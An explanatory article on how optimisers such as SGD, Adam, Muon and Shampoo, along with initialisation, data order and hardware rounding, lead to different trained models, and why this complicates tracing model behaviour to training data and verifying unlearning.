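# How optimiser choice and initialisation complicate tracing model behaviour to training data and verifying unlearning

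## How can the same data produce different models?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the outputs its developers want. Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Machine unlearning tries to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain data would have produced. Both rely on comparing an existing model with one trained on different data, but the data alone do not determine either model. Two training runs can fit the same examples equally well but end with different weights and give different answers to inputs outside the training set.

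### Loss, gradient and update

Developers measure a network's errors with a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs move away from their targets. A common loss squares the gap between output and target, so a perfect fit has a loss of zero. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates, each of which moves the weights a short way in a direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to its own slope, and the learning rate sets the proportion. Adam, the usual choice for large language models, rescales each weight's movement using a running record of that weight's past gradients.

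Computing the gradient over a large training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a batch, a small group of examples drawn at random, and take one step per batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The weights also need starting values, and choosing them is called initialisation. The values are usually random. One exercise in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, for example, draws them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence. A developer who changes only the seed therefore gets different starting weights and a different order of batches from the same data.

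### One training example, three models

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It is trained on one example, A, with input (2, 1) and target 3. The prediction for A is 2w₁ + w₂, the loss is ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 3)², and the gradient is (2w₁ + w₂ − 3) × (2, 1), which is the error multiplied by the input.

Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. The prediction is 0, the error is −3 and the gradient is (−6, −3), so the first step moves the weights to (0.6, 0.3) and the prediction to 1.5. The second step reaches (0.9, 0.45), with a prediction of 2.25. The error halves at every step and the weights settle at (1.2, 0.6), where 2 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 3. Since every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), w₁ always moves twice as far as w₂. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that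 if gradient descent on a linear model like this one reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss point nearest to its starting weights, whatever the learning rate or batch size.

Sign descent, a different optimiser, ignores the size of each slope and uses only its sign, so every weight with a non-zero slope moves by the same small amount. From (0, 0), with steps of 0.1, the weights pass through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) and reach (1, 1) after ten steps, which also fits A, since 2 + 1 = 3. The rule resembles Adam because Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. On the first step, this division leaves only the sign, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Qu, Huang and Horvath use sign descent as a simple proxy for Adam in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). They prove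 that on a single example, from zero weights and with steps that shrink slowly enough, it ends at the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. For A that is (1, 1), whose largest weight is 1, compared with 1.2 for the gradient descent solution.

If gradient descent starts at (0, 3), the prediction for A is already 3, so the error and the gradient are both zero and the weights stay at (0, 3).

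| Training run | Final weights | Prediction for A | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

All three models have a loss of zero, but they disagree on the input (1, 0), for which the prediction is w₁. Nothing in A rules out any of these answers, because any value of w₁ fits A perfectly when w₂ = 3 − 2w₁.

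The start at (0, 3) is deliberately far from zero. Gradient descent from a start at (a, b) ends with a prediction of 1.2 + (a − 2b)/5 for the query, so random starting weights of about 0.01 would shift the prediction by less than 0.01 in most runs. Starting at (0, 3) is more like training a model on new data after earlier training has moved its weights far from zero and given it an answer to A.

A is the only training example, yet its effect on the model's answer to (1, 0) differs between the runs. Training on A moved the answer from 0 to 1.2 under gradient descent from (0, 0), and from 0 to 1 under sign descent from the same weights. In the run that began at (0, 3), A changed nothing, and the answer was 0 before and after training. Without A there is nothing to train on, so removing its influence means returning to the starting weights. That reverses the training in the two runs from (0,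 0), but the model at (0, 3) needs no change, although it predicts A's target perfectly. A good fit to an example is therefore poor evidence that the example shaped the model. An instruction to restore the model "without A" is also incomplete until someone specifies the initialisation and, if other training data remain, the optimiser.

### Convex and non-convex losses

Unusually, the two-weight model has a convex loss, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss graph never passes below the graph. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. With a convex loss, every local minimum has the lowest loss possible. If a lower point existed elsewhere, the loss would start falling at once along the straight path towards it, so the setting would not be a local minimum. Any sound optimiser with a suitable learning rate therefore reaches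 the same minimum loss, provided a minimum exists. On example A, any learning rate above 0.4 makes gradient descent overshoot by more at each step, so the error grows.

Training runs can reach the same loss with different weights. Thomas (2018), in *Convexity*, a set of notes on mathematics for machine learning, distinguishes strictly convex functions from merely convex ones. If the loss is strictly convex, the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph except at its ends. Such a loss has at most one minimum, so every optimiser that reaches it finds the same weights. A loss that is merely convex can have a flat bottom. For example, the function max(|x| − 1, 0), from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convexity*, takes its lowest value everywhere between −1 and 1. The loss on A has a flat bottom along the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 3, and the three runs stopped at different points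 on it.

The flat bottom exists because the model is over-parameterised, meaning it has more adjustable weights than the training data can determine. One example gives one equation, but determining two weights takes two. A second example whose input points in a different direction would give the missing equation. The lines of solutions to the two equations would cross at a single point, and gradient descent would reach that point from any starting weights. Enough varied data therefore removes a linear model's dependence on its starting weights.

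A neural network's loss stops being convex once the network has more than one layer. The smallest example multiplies the input by a weight a and then by a weight b. For input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². It is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them, which a convex loss would not allow. The zero-loss points form two separate curves, and gradient descent ends on one of them if it starts from (0.5, 0.5) and on the other if it starts from (−0.5, −0.5). The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), but this is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

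The variety in this chain is harmless because every setting with ab = 1 computes the same function. Larger networks also have many harmless duplicates. Swapping two hidden units (the intermediate values that a layer computes), along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* is to prove that a network with d units in its one hidden layer has at least d! equivalent solutions for each local minimum. For ten units, d! is 3,628,800. To decide whether two trained networks differ, we should therefore compare their outputs rather than their individual weights.

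Over-parameterised networks also have flat valleys, connected regions of weights with equally low loss. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves that the best settings of these networks are not isolated points. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) considers a network with just enough units to reach zero loss, whose solutions are separate points that differ only in the order of the units. Adding one unit to each layer joins these points into a single connected set. According to *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020), the valleys usually curve, so a straight line between two points on the valley floor leaves the floor. The loss is therefore typically not convex, even in a small neighbourhood of a perfect solution.

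When the training set is limited, moving along such a valley can change a network's outputs on other inputs while its outputs on the training examples stay fixed, just as moving along the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 does in the small model. But a network's valleys are curved and have many dimensions, so in general no formula as simple as "the nearest point to the start" gives the point where a run will stop.

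### The worry about bad local minima

For decades researchers worried instead that training would get stuck at a high loss. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the relatively small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, and that this reputation helped push the field towards methods with convex losses, such as kernel machines and boosting. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that practical success eased this worry more than proofs did. Researchers first trained networks one layer at a time to find a good starting point, and then found that careful initialisation and a well-chosen optimiser were enough.

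Several researchers had noticed that large networks kept reaching similar performance from run to run, and Choromanska and colleagues tried to explain this using a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In that model, the number of local minima with a high loss shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The explanation depends on assumptions they call possibly unrealistic, such as that the inputs along different paths through the network are independent of one another. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) showed without any such assumption that in deep linear networks, which stack layers with no non-linear step between them, every local minimum is global and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. The chain of a and b is the smallest such network. His extension to ordinary non-linear networks again relied on an independence assumption.

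The guarantee does not hold for networks in general. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) presents datasets for which the loss has a strongly suboptimal local minimum, and *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) proves that suboptimal local minima exist in arbitrarily wide networks with certain smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid. Yet training large networks by standard methods rarely seems to end in bad minima. A survey, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), found much progress in explaining why, but no fully satisfying answer.

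Large networks usually reach a low loss, but not necessarily the same low-loss solution. Choromanska and colleagues judged minima equivalent when they gave similar performance on a test set, which is an average over many inputs. Two classifiers that each get 95 of 100 test images right have the same average even if they fail on entirely different images. This may not matter much to someone choosing a model by its accuracy, but attribution and unlearning often concern a single output, such as one answer that a developer wants to explain or one passage that a rights holder wants removed. Two equally accurate models can disagree completely on that output. Pascanu and colleagues argue that because the field succeeded in reaching low loss, researchers came to judge optimisers mainly by speed, as if the loss were convex, and neglected the different solutions that different optimisers reach.

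## How does the optimiser affect what a network learns?

Optimisers all lower the loss in small steps, but they differ in how they measure the size of a step. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse derive several popular optimisers by varying only this measure. The measure determines how much each weight changes relative to the others in a step, and over thousands of steps this can lead to different low-loss solutions.

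### Steepest descent under three norms

If the gradient of the loss is g and the optimiser changes the weights by a small step d, the loss changes by roughly g·d, the sum over all weights of each weight's slope times its movement. Steepest descent takes the step that makes this sum as negative as possible without exceeding a size limit η. That step depends on the norm, the formula used to measure its size.

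The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length. A limit on this length applies to all the weights together, so the best step changes each weight in proportion to its slope. That step points directly against the gradient, which makes it gradient descent.

The largest-coordinate norm measures a step by the largest change in any single weight. Once one weight has moved by η, every other weight can also move by η without making the step larger. The best step therefore moves every weight with a non-zero slope by η, which is sign descent. For the gradient (−6, −3) from the two-weight example, a step of size 0.1 is about (0.089, 0.045) under the Euclidean norm and (0.1, 0.1) under the largest-coordinate norm.

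The spectral norm applies to matrices, and most of a network's weights belong to matrices that turn one layer's values into the next layer's. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of separate channels:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with a strength equal to its singular value s. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. Once one channel of a step has strength η, all the others can have strength η without increasing the spectral norm. The best step therefore keeps the gradient's channels but gives them all strength η. In matrix notation it is −ηUVᵀ, where U and V contain the output and input directions. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes UVᵀ as the semi-orthogonal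 matrix closest to the gradient, meaning the closest one whose singular values all equal 1.

Consider a gradient with singular values 3 and 0.1, such as the matrix with rows (1.55, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.55). Its strong channel responds to the sum of the two inputs and its weak channel to their difference. Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, the three steps are:

| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Strength in the strong channel | Strength in the weak channel |
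|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.55, 1.45), (1.45, 1.55) | 3 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent changes the strong channel 30 times as much as the weak one, while spectral descent changes both equally. Sign descent leaves the weak channel unchanged, because all four entries of the gradient are positive. But for a gradient with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), which has the same singular values, sign descent gives an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), as spectral descent does. The effect of sign descent on a weak channel therefore depends on how the channels line up with individual weights.

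### The update rules of SGD, Adam, Shampoo and Muon

SGD subtracts the batch gradient g times the learning rate η from the weights w, so w ← w − ηg. Many practitioners add momentum, which replaces g with a decaying sum of gradients, m ← μm + g, where μ lies between 0 and 1. Momentum smooths the noise from one batch to the next.

Adam's running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares enter its update as follows:

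m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t to get m̂ and v̂. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The constant ε prevents division by zero. With β₁, β₂ and ε set to zero, the update for each weight is g/|g|, which is sign descent. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step.

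Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies spectral descent to a momentum matrix:

B ← μB + G

B = USVᵀ

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Here S holds the singular values, which Muon discards. A full decomposition at every step would be slow, so implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. They usually use Adam for the model's input embeddings and output layer. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 have used Muon.

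Shampoo, an older optimiser, accumulates L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG for each weight matrix, then updates W ← W − ηL^(−1/4)GR^(−1/4). *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that Shampoo is also spectral descent if it uses only the current gradient instead of the accumulated sums. A channel of strength s then contributes s² to both L and R. Raising s² to the power −1/4 gives s^(−1/2), so the channel's strength in the update is s^(−1/2) × s × s^(−1/2) = 1.

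### Which margin each optimiser maximises

Training in the two-weight example stopped at a perfect fit, but a classifier trained with the logistic loss has no such stopping point. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the output f decides the class. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), keeps falling as yf grows but never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can lower the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and theorists study which direction they settle into.

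The margin helps to answer this question. It is the smallest value of y × f (the label times the network's output) over the training examples, computed after dividing the weights by their norm. A positive margin means that every example is on the correct side of the boundary, and a larger margin means that the example closest to being misclassified is further from it. Each choice of norm gives its own margin and its own best direction for the weights, which is the direction that maximises that margin.

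Suppose a linear model is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and label +1. As in the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero weights moves along (2, 1), and sign descent moves along (1, 1). The first direction gives the largest margin when the size of the weights is measured by the Euclidean norm, and the second when it is measured by the largest absolute coordinate. Both models classify the training example correctly, but for the input (1, −1.5), the model trained with gradient descent gives a positive output and the one trained with sign descent gives a negative output.

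Theorists have established this pattern in general for linear models. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trace the first result to Soudry and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin. Gunasekar and colleagues then extended the result to steepest descent under any norm. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Adam without ε maximises the largest-coordinate margin, and Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin in multiclass problems. The results for Adam and Muon require a learning rate that shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

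Gronich and Vardi extend the pattern to smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number α multiplies its output by α^L, for some fixed L. For example, a network without bias terms is homogeneous if its activation function is the square of max(0, z). They prove that, under certain conditions, the direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin under the optimiser's own norm, which for Muon is the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. Every direction that maximises the margin satisfies the KKT conditions, but other directions may too, because the margin problem for a network is not convex. The theorem therefore narrows down the solutions an optimiser can reach but does not guarantee the largest margin.

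The proof treats training as continuous, with infinitely small steps, on a two-class problem. It assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the margin stays positive. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), where t is time, but its integral over time must be infinite. A rate of 1/t meets both conditions when L is greater than 1. Momentum mixes old gradients with new ones, and when the learning rate shrinks fast enough, this mixture comes to match the current gradient. For Adam, the learning rate must also never increase, β₁ must not exceed β₂, and ε must be zero.

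When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the other weights, the relevant norm is a hybrid that depends on the ratio of their learning rates. A developer can therefore change which solution training approaches by changing only this ratio.

In 2021 a team led by Wang had reached a different conclusion, proving that some adaptive methods, including a version of Adam without momentum, share gradient descent's bias towards the Euclidean margin. Their proof kept ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, above zero. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁸ and two weights have steady gradients of 0.002 and 0.001. Adam divides each gradient by roughly its own size, so both weights move equally far. Much later, when the gradients are 2 × 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹², ε is far larger than either. Adam then divides both by nearly the same number, so the first weight moves twice as far as the second, as it would under gradient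 descent. The 2021 theorem describes this final stage. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training.

They tested the theory by training two-layer networks to sort 2,048 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into odd and even. Each run continued until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, and results were averaged over ten seeds. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reached the largest margin under the largest-coordinate norm, followed by Adam. For every optimiser, the direction of the weights barely changed in the second half of training, as the theorem assumes. The ranking was the same with the ordinary activation max(0, z), which is not smooth and is covered by the theorem only under an extra assumption.

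The margin theorems do not predict what a particular language model will learn, because language models are far from meeting the theorems' conditions. The models' attention layers are not homogeneous, and developers rarely train a model until it fits every example. Developers also train in batches, and Gronich and Vardi cite a 2025 result by Baek and colleagues that Adam's bias on batches can differ from its bias on the full dataset. AdamW's weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that AdamW leads towards KKT points of a different problem, minimising the loss while keeping every weight below a fixed size.

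### Which features a network picks up

Margins are properties of weights, so it is not obvious what they mean for a model's behaviour. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) connects the choice of optimiser to the features a network uses. In its theoretical example, one class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent.

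In a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, and the decision boundary becomes straight. Sign descent changes a unit's horizontal and vertical weights by equal amounts, even when the vertical slope is much smaller. Half the units end up pointing diagonally, and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained on 5,000 points with an ordinary loss, Adam's boundary also bent, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

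The gap widens when a simple feature is misleading. In one experiment, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green patch. At test time the researchers swapped the colours. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 86% for a network trained with Adam. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the images, while the Adam network agreed on 84%. This suggests that the SGD network had learned a simpler rule.

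In a harder test, each image had a digit, 0 or 1, stacked on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. On the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both networks mostly relied on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 71.04% with SGD and 84.66% with Adam. This suggests that both networks had already learned something about vehicles without using it much, and that the one trained with Adam had learned more.

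Vasudeva and colleagues note that a bias towards simple features can be an advantage on test data that resemble the training data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single pixel gave a misleading clue to a digit's class. When the pixel was faint, the digit itself was the dominant feature, so SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon. As the pixel grew brighter, SGD relied on it more, and Muon, which learned both features at once, overtook SGD. The optimiser's effect on which features a network learns therefore depends on the data.

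### Forgetting and internal representations

Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo on a task where a network can forget what it learned earlier. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from the same weights. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each version when the test error was lowest. At the end, Shampoo had the highest average accuracy over the three versions. Since each optimiser had stopped at its best point on every version, the researchers attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting.

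The network trained with Shampoo also had a lower effective rank, meaning its hidden units' values varied mainly along fewer directions. Pascanu and colleagues argue that SGD and AdamW adjust each weight without accounting for how that changes the slopes of the others. The weights overshoot and need correcting, which leaves traces in directions the task does not need. Shampoo accounts for some of these interactions between weights. If each task occupies fewer directions, learning the next one overwrites less of what the network has learned.

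In another test, a network was trained on two digit classes for one pass through their images, then on the next two, and so on. With Adam it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its internal responses to different digits overlapped less. Pascanu and colleagues present these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a method. The explanation also needs care outside these tests, because low rank is not a general property of spectral optimisers. Liu and colleagues found that after pretraining GPT-2, a small language model, the weight matrices had an average stable rank of 114.72 with Muon and 65.75 with AdamW. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, so it roughly counts the strong channels. Muon therefore gave higher-rank weights than AdamW,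 while its close relative Shampoo gave lower-rank hidden values, though these are different quantities measured on different tasks.

### Flat and sharp minima

Many experiments have found that SGD with small batches ends at flatter minima than training on the full dataset, and that these solutions often do better on new data. At a flat minimum, moderate changes in the weights barely raise the loss, while at a sharp minimum they raise it quickly. A common explanation for the flatter minima is that noise from the batches moves the weights out of sharp ones.

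Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD in batches of 64 images with L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate curvature and computes each step from the full dataset. They trained four kinds of small network on MNIST from 75 random starting points per method, and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They searched for a low-loss path between 300 random pairs of solutions and recorded the highest loss on each path, called the barrier. In three of the four kinds of network, barriers were lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions.

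L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD but usually overfitted. When Yu and Morozov instead used the weights with the lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well on test images, and in two of the four kinds of network the separation between the clusters of SGD and L-BFGS weights almost disappeared. Part of the difference had therefore come from training for too long. L-BFGS also uses curvature and has no batch noise, so the experiment changed two things at once and does not show which of them caused the remaining difference.

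Flatness can differ between weights that compute the same function. The chain that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but its sharpest curvature, a² + b², is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. Similarly, reordering a network's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged but can put a barrier between the old and new weights. Landscape measurements therefore show that optimisers reach different weights, but not that the resulting models behave differently.

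### Rare facts and memorised text in language models

These differences matter for attribution in language models because a developer may want to know whether a model learned a fact from a handful of documents. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a weight matrix as a store of facts, each linking a subject, such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to an answer, "New York City". If the facts are unrelated to one another, each has its own channel in the gradient, with a strength that reflects how often the fact appears in the training data. In the matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1, the strong channel would belong to a fact that appears 30 times as often as the other. Gradient descent would learn the common fact first, while Muon would learn both at the same rate.

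Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model with many facts, some common and some rare. Suppose one step from zero weights is large enough to give the best-learned fact a probability close to 1. With Muon, the worst-learned fact then has almost the same probability, but with gradient descent its probability tends to zero as the number of facts grows. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, can behave either way depending on how the model represents the facts as numbers, just as it did for the two matrices with the same singular values.

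They also trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on the frequent people whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. Adam did better than SGD on the rare people, and Muon did much better than Adam. Most of Muon's gain remained when they used it only for the feed-forward layers and part of the attention layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, and used Adam for the rest of the attention layers.

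Timing explains some of this gap. In the one-layer model, the imbalance between facts shrinks again once all of them are well learned, so a slower optimiser may catch up if training continues. Timing does not explain the whole gap, because gradient descent still learned the facts less evenly than Muon at the same average loss. The optimiser therefore probably affects how much a model retains from a rare document. Wang and colleagues did not remove any documents and retrain, so they did not measure influence directly.

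Learning rare facts quickly may have a cost. Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary text with sequences in which they had shuffled the tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Shuffled text has no grammar to exploit, so a model can reproduce it only by rote. After training, each model received 128 tokens of a training sequence and had to continue it exactly. The results for the next eight tokens were:

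| Optimiser | Exact continuations, ordinary text | Exact continuations, shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon reproduced more shuffled text and less ordinary text than the other optimisers. Liu and colleagues suggest that Muon makes rote learning easy because each update strengthens all channels equally, so the model starts memorising before it has fully learned the patterns of the language. The final losses differ widely, so some of Muon's lead on shuffled text may be due to its training having progressed further. But slower progress alone would not explain why SGD did best on ordinary text. A comparison at equal training loss would separate the two explanations.

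### Reparameterisation can mimic an optimiser

A bias attributed to an optimiser may not belong to it, since rewriting the model can have the same effect. Pascanu and colleagues discuss the example of Power-propagation, a method for making networks sparse by leaving most weights near zero. In a simple case, it replaces a positive weight θ with φ² and trains φ by gradient descent. If the slope of the loss is g with respect to θ, it is 2φg with respect to φ, and a step with learning rate η changes φ by −2ηφg. Since θ changes by about 2φ times as much as φ, it changes by roughly −4ηφ²g, or −4ηθg. With equal slopes, a weight of 1 thus moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01. Small weights tend to stay small, and developers can delete many of them with little loss of accuracy.

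A developer could get almost the same movement by leaving the model unchanged and multiplying each slope by 4θ before the update. Gradient descent on the rewritten model is therefore equivalent to a different optimiser on the original one. Pascanu and colleagues accept this equivalence, but reply that one form may be easier to use and that developers who fine-tune an existing model can change the optimiser but usually not the architecture.

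Despite this objection, the choice of optimiser still matters, but the resulting bias also depends on how the model is parameterised. Two developers who both use gradient descent can reach different solutions if they parameterise the same model differently. Anyone who wants to reproduce a training run therefore needs to know both the optimiser and the parameterisation.

### Unequal tuning and stopping

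An apparent optimiser effect can also come from a poor choice of settings. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) trained a one-layer language-model network on addition modulo 97, where the sum starts again from zero at 97. With AdamW, all three runs memorised the training data after about 200 steps. With plain SGD and the same learning rate and weight decay, none of the three runs did so in 20,000 steps, and training accuracy never exceeded 1.9%. The weight decay had overwhelmed SGD's much smaller updates, so the comparison was not a fair test of what SGD can learn. The paper also warns that it covered only one configuration.

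Separate tuning, as in the experiments by Pascanu and colleagues, avoids this problem. Another problem is that one optimiser may have made more progress than the other. Vasudeva and colleagues ruled this out by comparing networks at comparable training loss, in a test with artificial yes-or-no features. The network trained with Adam classified 97.87% of test cases correctly, compared with 89.58% for SGD, and relied less on a misleading feature.

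Comparisons of how much different optimisers cause forgetting should also control for the optimiser used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each version with both optimisers at many learning rates. At the same performance on the new task, models forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimiser that had been used to pretrain them. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss in models pretrained with AdamW, and attributes part of the gap between optimisers to this kind of mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. An experiment that fine-tunes only models pretrained with AdamW may therefore wrongly suggest that Muon causes more forgetting in general.

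Learning rates explain some of the remaining difference. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports experiments on models with 1.2 billion weights and on Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion. When each optimiser used its best learning rate, the one that changed the model's output probabilities less also preserved more of its earlier abilities, for all four starting models. In the 1.2-billion-weight models, those trained with AdamW and Muon forgot similar amounts of earlier fine-tuning when their outputs had changed by the same amount. Keeping the pretraining optimiser gave a modest further benefit in preserving what the model learned in pretraining. Much of the apparent difference between update rules may therefore come from how much each one changes the model's outputs.

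### Evidence from larger models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from MNIST networks and language models with fewer than 200 million weights, because a fair comparison requires training the same model many times. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and again AdamW, the optimiser used in pretraining, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. They could not run the reverse test because no suitable open model of that size had been pretrained with Muon.

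Larger experiments have changed some optimiser rankings. Wang and colleagues cite findings that Muon trains language models nearly twice as fast as Adam. According to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), this advantage shrinks as models and datasets grow if the optimisers are carefully tuned. The paper also finds that Muon gives better performance after fine-tuning when models are pretrained on little data, but AdamW overtakes it when there is enough pretraining data. It links the reversal to how well each model withstands small changes to its weights. An optimiser's effect measured on a small model can therefore reverse in one trained on more data.

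## How much do initialisation, data order and hardware matter?

Even with the same data and optimiser, a new seed can produce a different model, because it changes the starting weights and the order of the batches. In many training setups, the seed also determines other random choices, such as where to crop each image. Parallel hardware adds small rounding differences that the seed does not control.

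The two-weight model shows how data order can matter. Suppose a second example, B, has input (1, 0) and target 0, and gradient descent takes one step on each example from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, the weights move to (0.6, 0.3) and then to (0.54, 0.3). If B comes first, the model already predicts its target, so only the step on A changes the weights, which end at (0.6, 0.3). With enough repetition both runs would reach (0, 3), the only setting that fits both examples. An over-parameterised network has many settings that fit its training data, so the effect of an early difference in order can last.

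Repeating a run also requires the optimiser's internal state. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a survey of how training depends on its own history, points out that resetting Adam's running averages can change later behaviour even when the weights and data stay the same.

### Rounding errors on parallel hardware

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. The resulting error in one gradient is tiny, but every later training step starts from slightly different weights.

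In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of ordinary GPU arithmetic separately from the effect of the seed. They trained image classifiers with new seeds and deterministic arithmetic, with one fixed seed and ordinary GPU arithmetic, and with new seeds and ordinary GPU arithmetic. For a large classifier trained on ImageNet, average accuracy was about 76.6% in all three conditions, with a standard deviation of at most 0.10 percentage points.

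The researchers also measured churn, the share of test examples on which two models disagree. Rounding differences alone caused less churn than new seeds, but still a substantial amount. A developer who fixes only the seed therefore removes only part of the variation. Deterministic software removes the rest, but it slows training by an amount that depends on the network and the GPU. In the worst case Zhuang and colleagues found, it added 746% to the training time.

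### Swapped units and loss barriers

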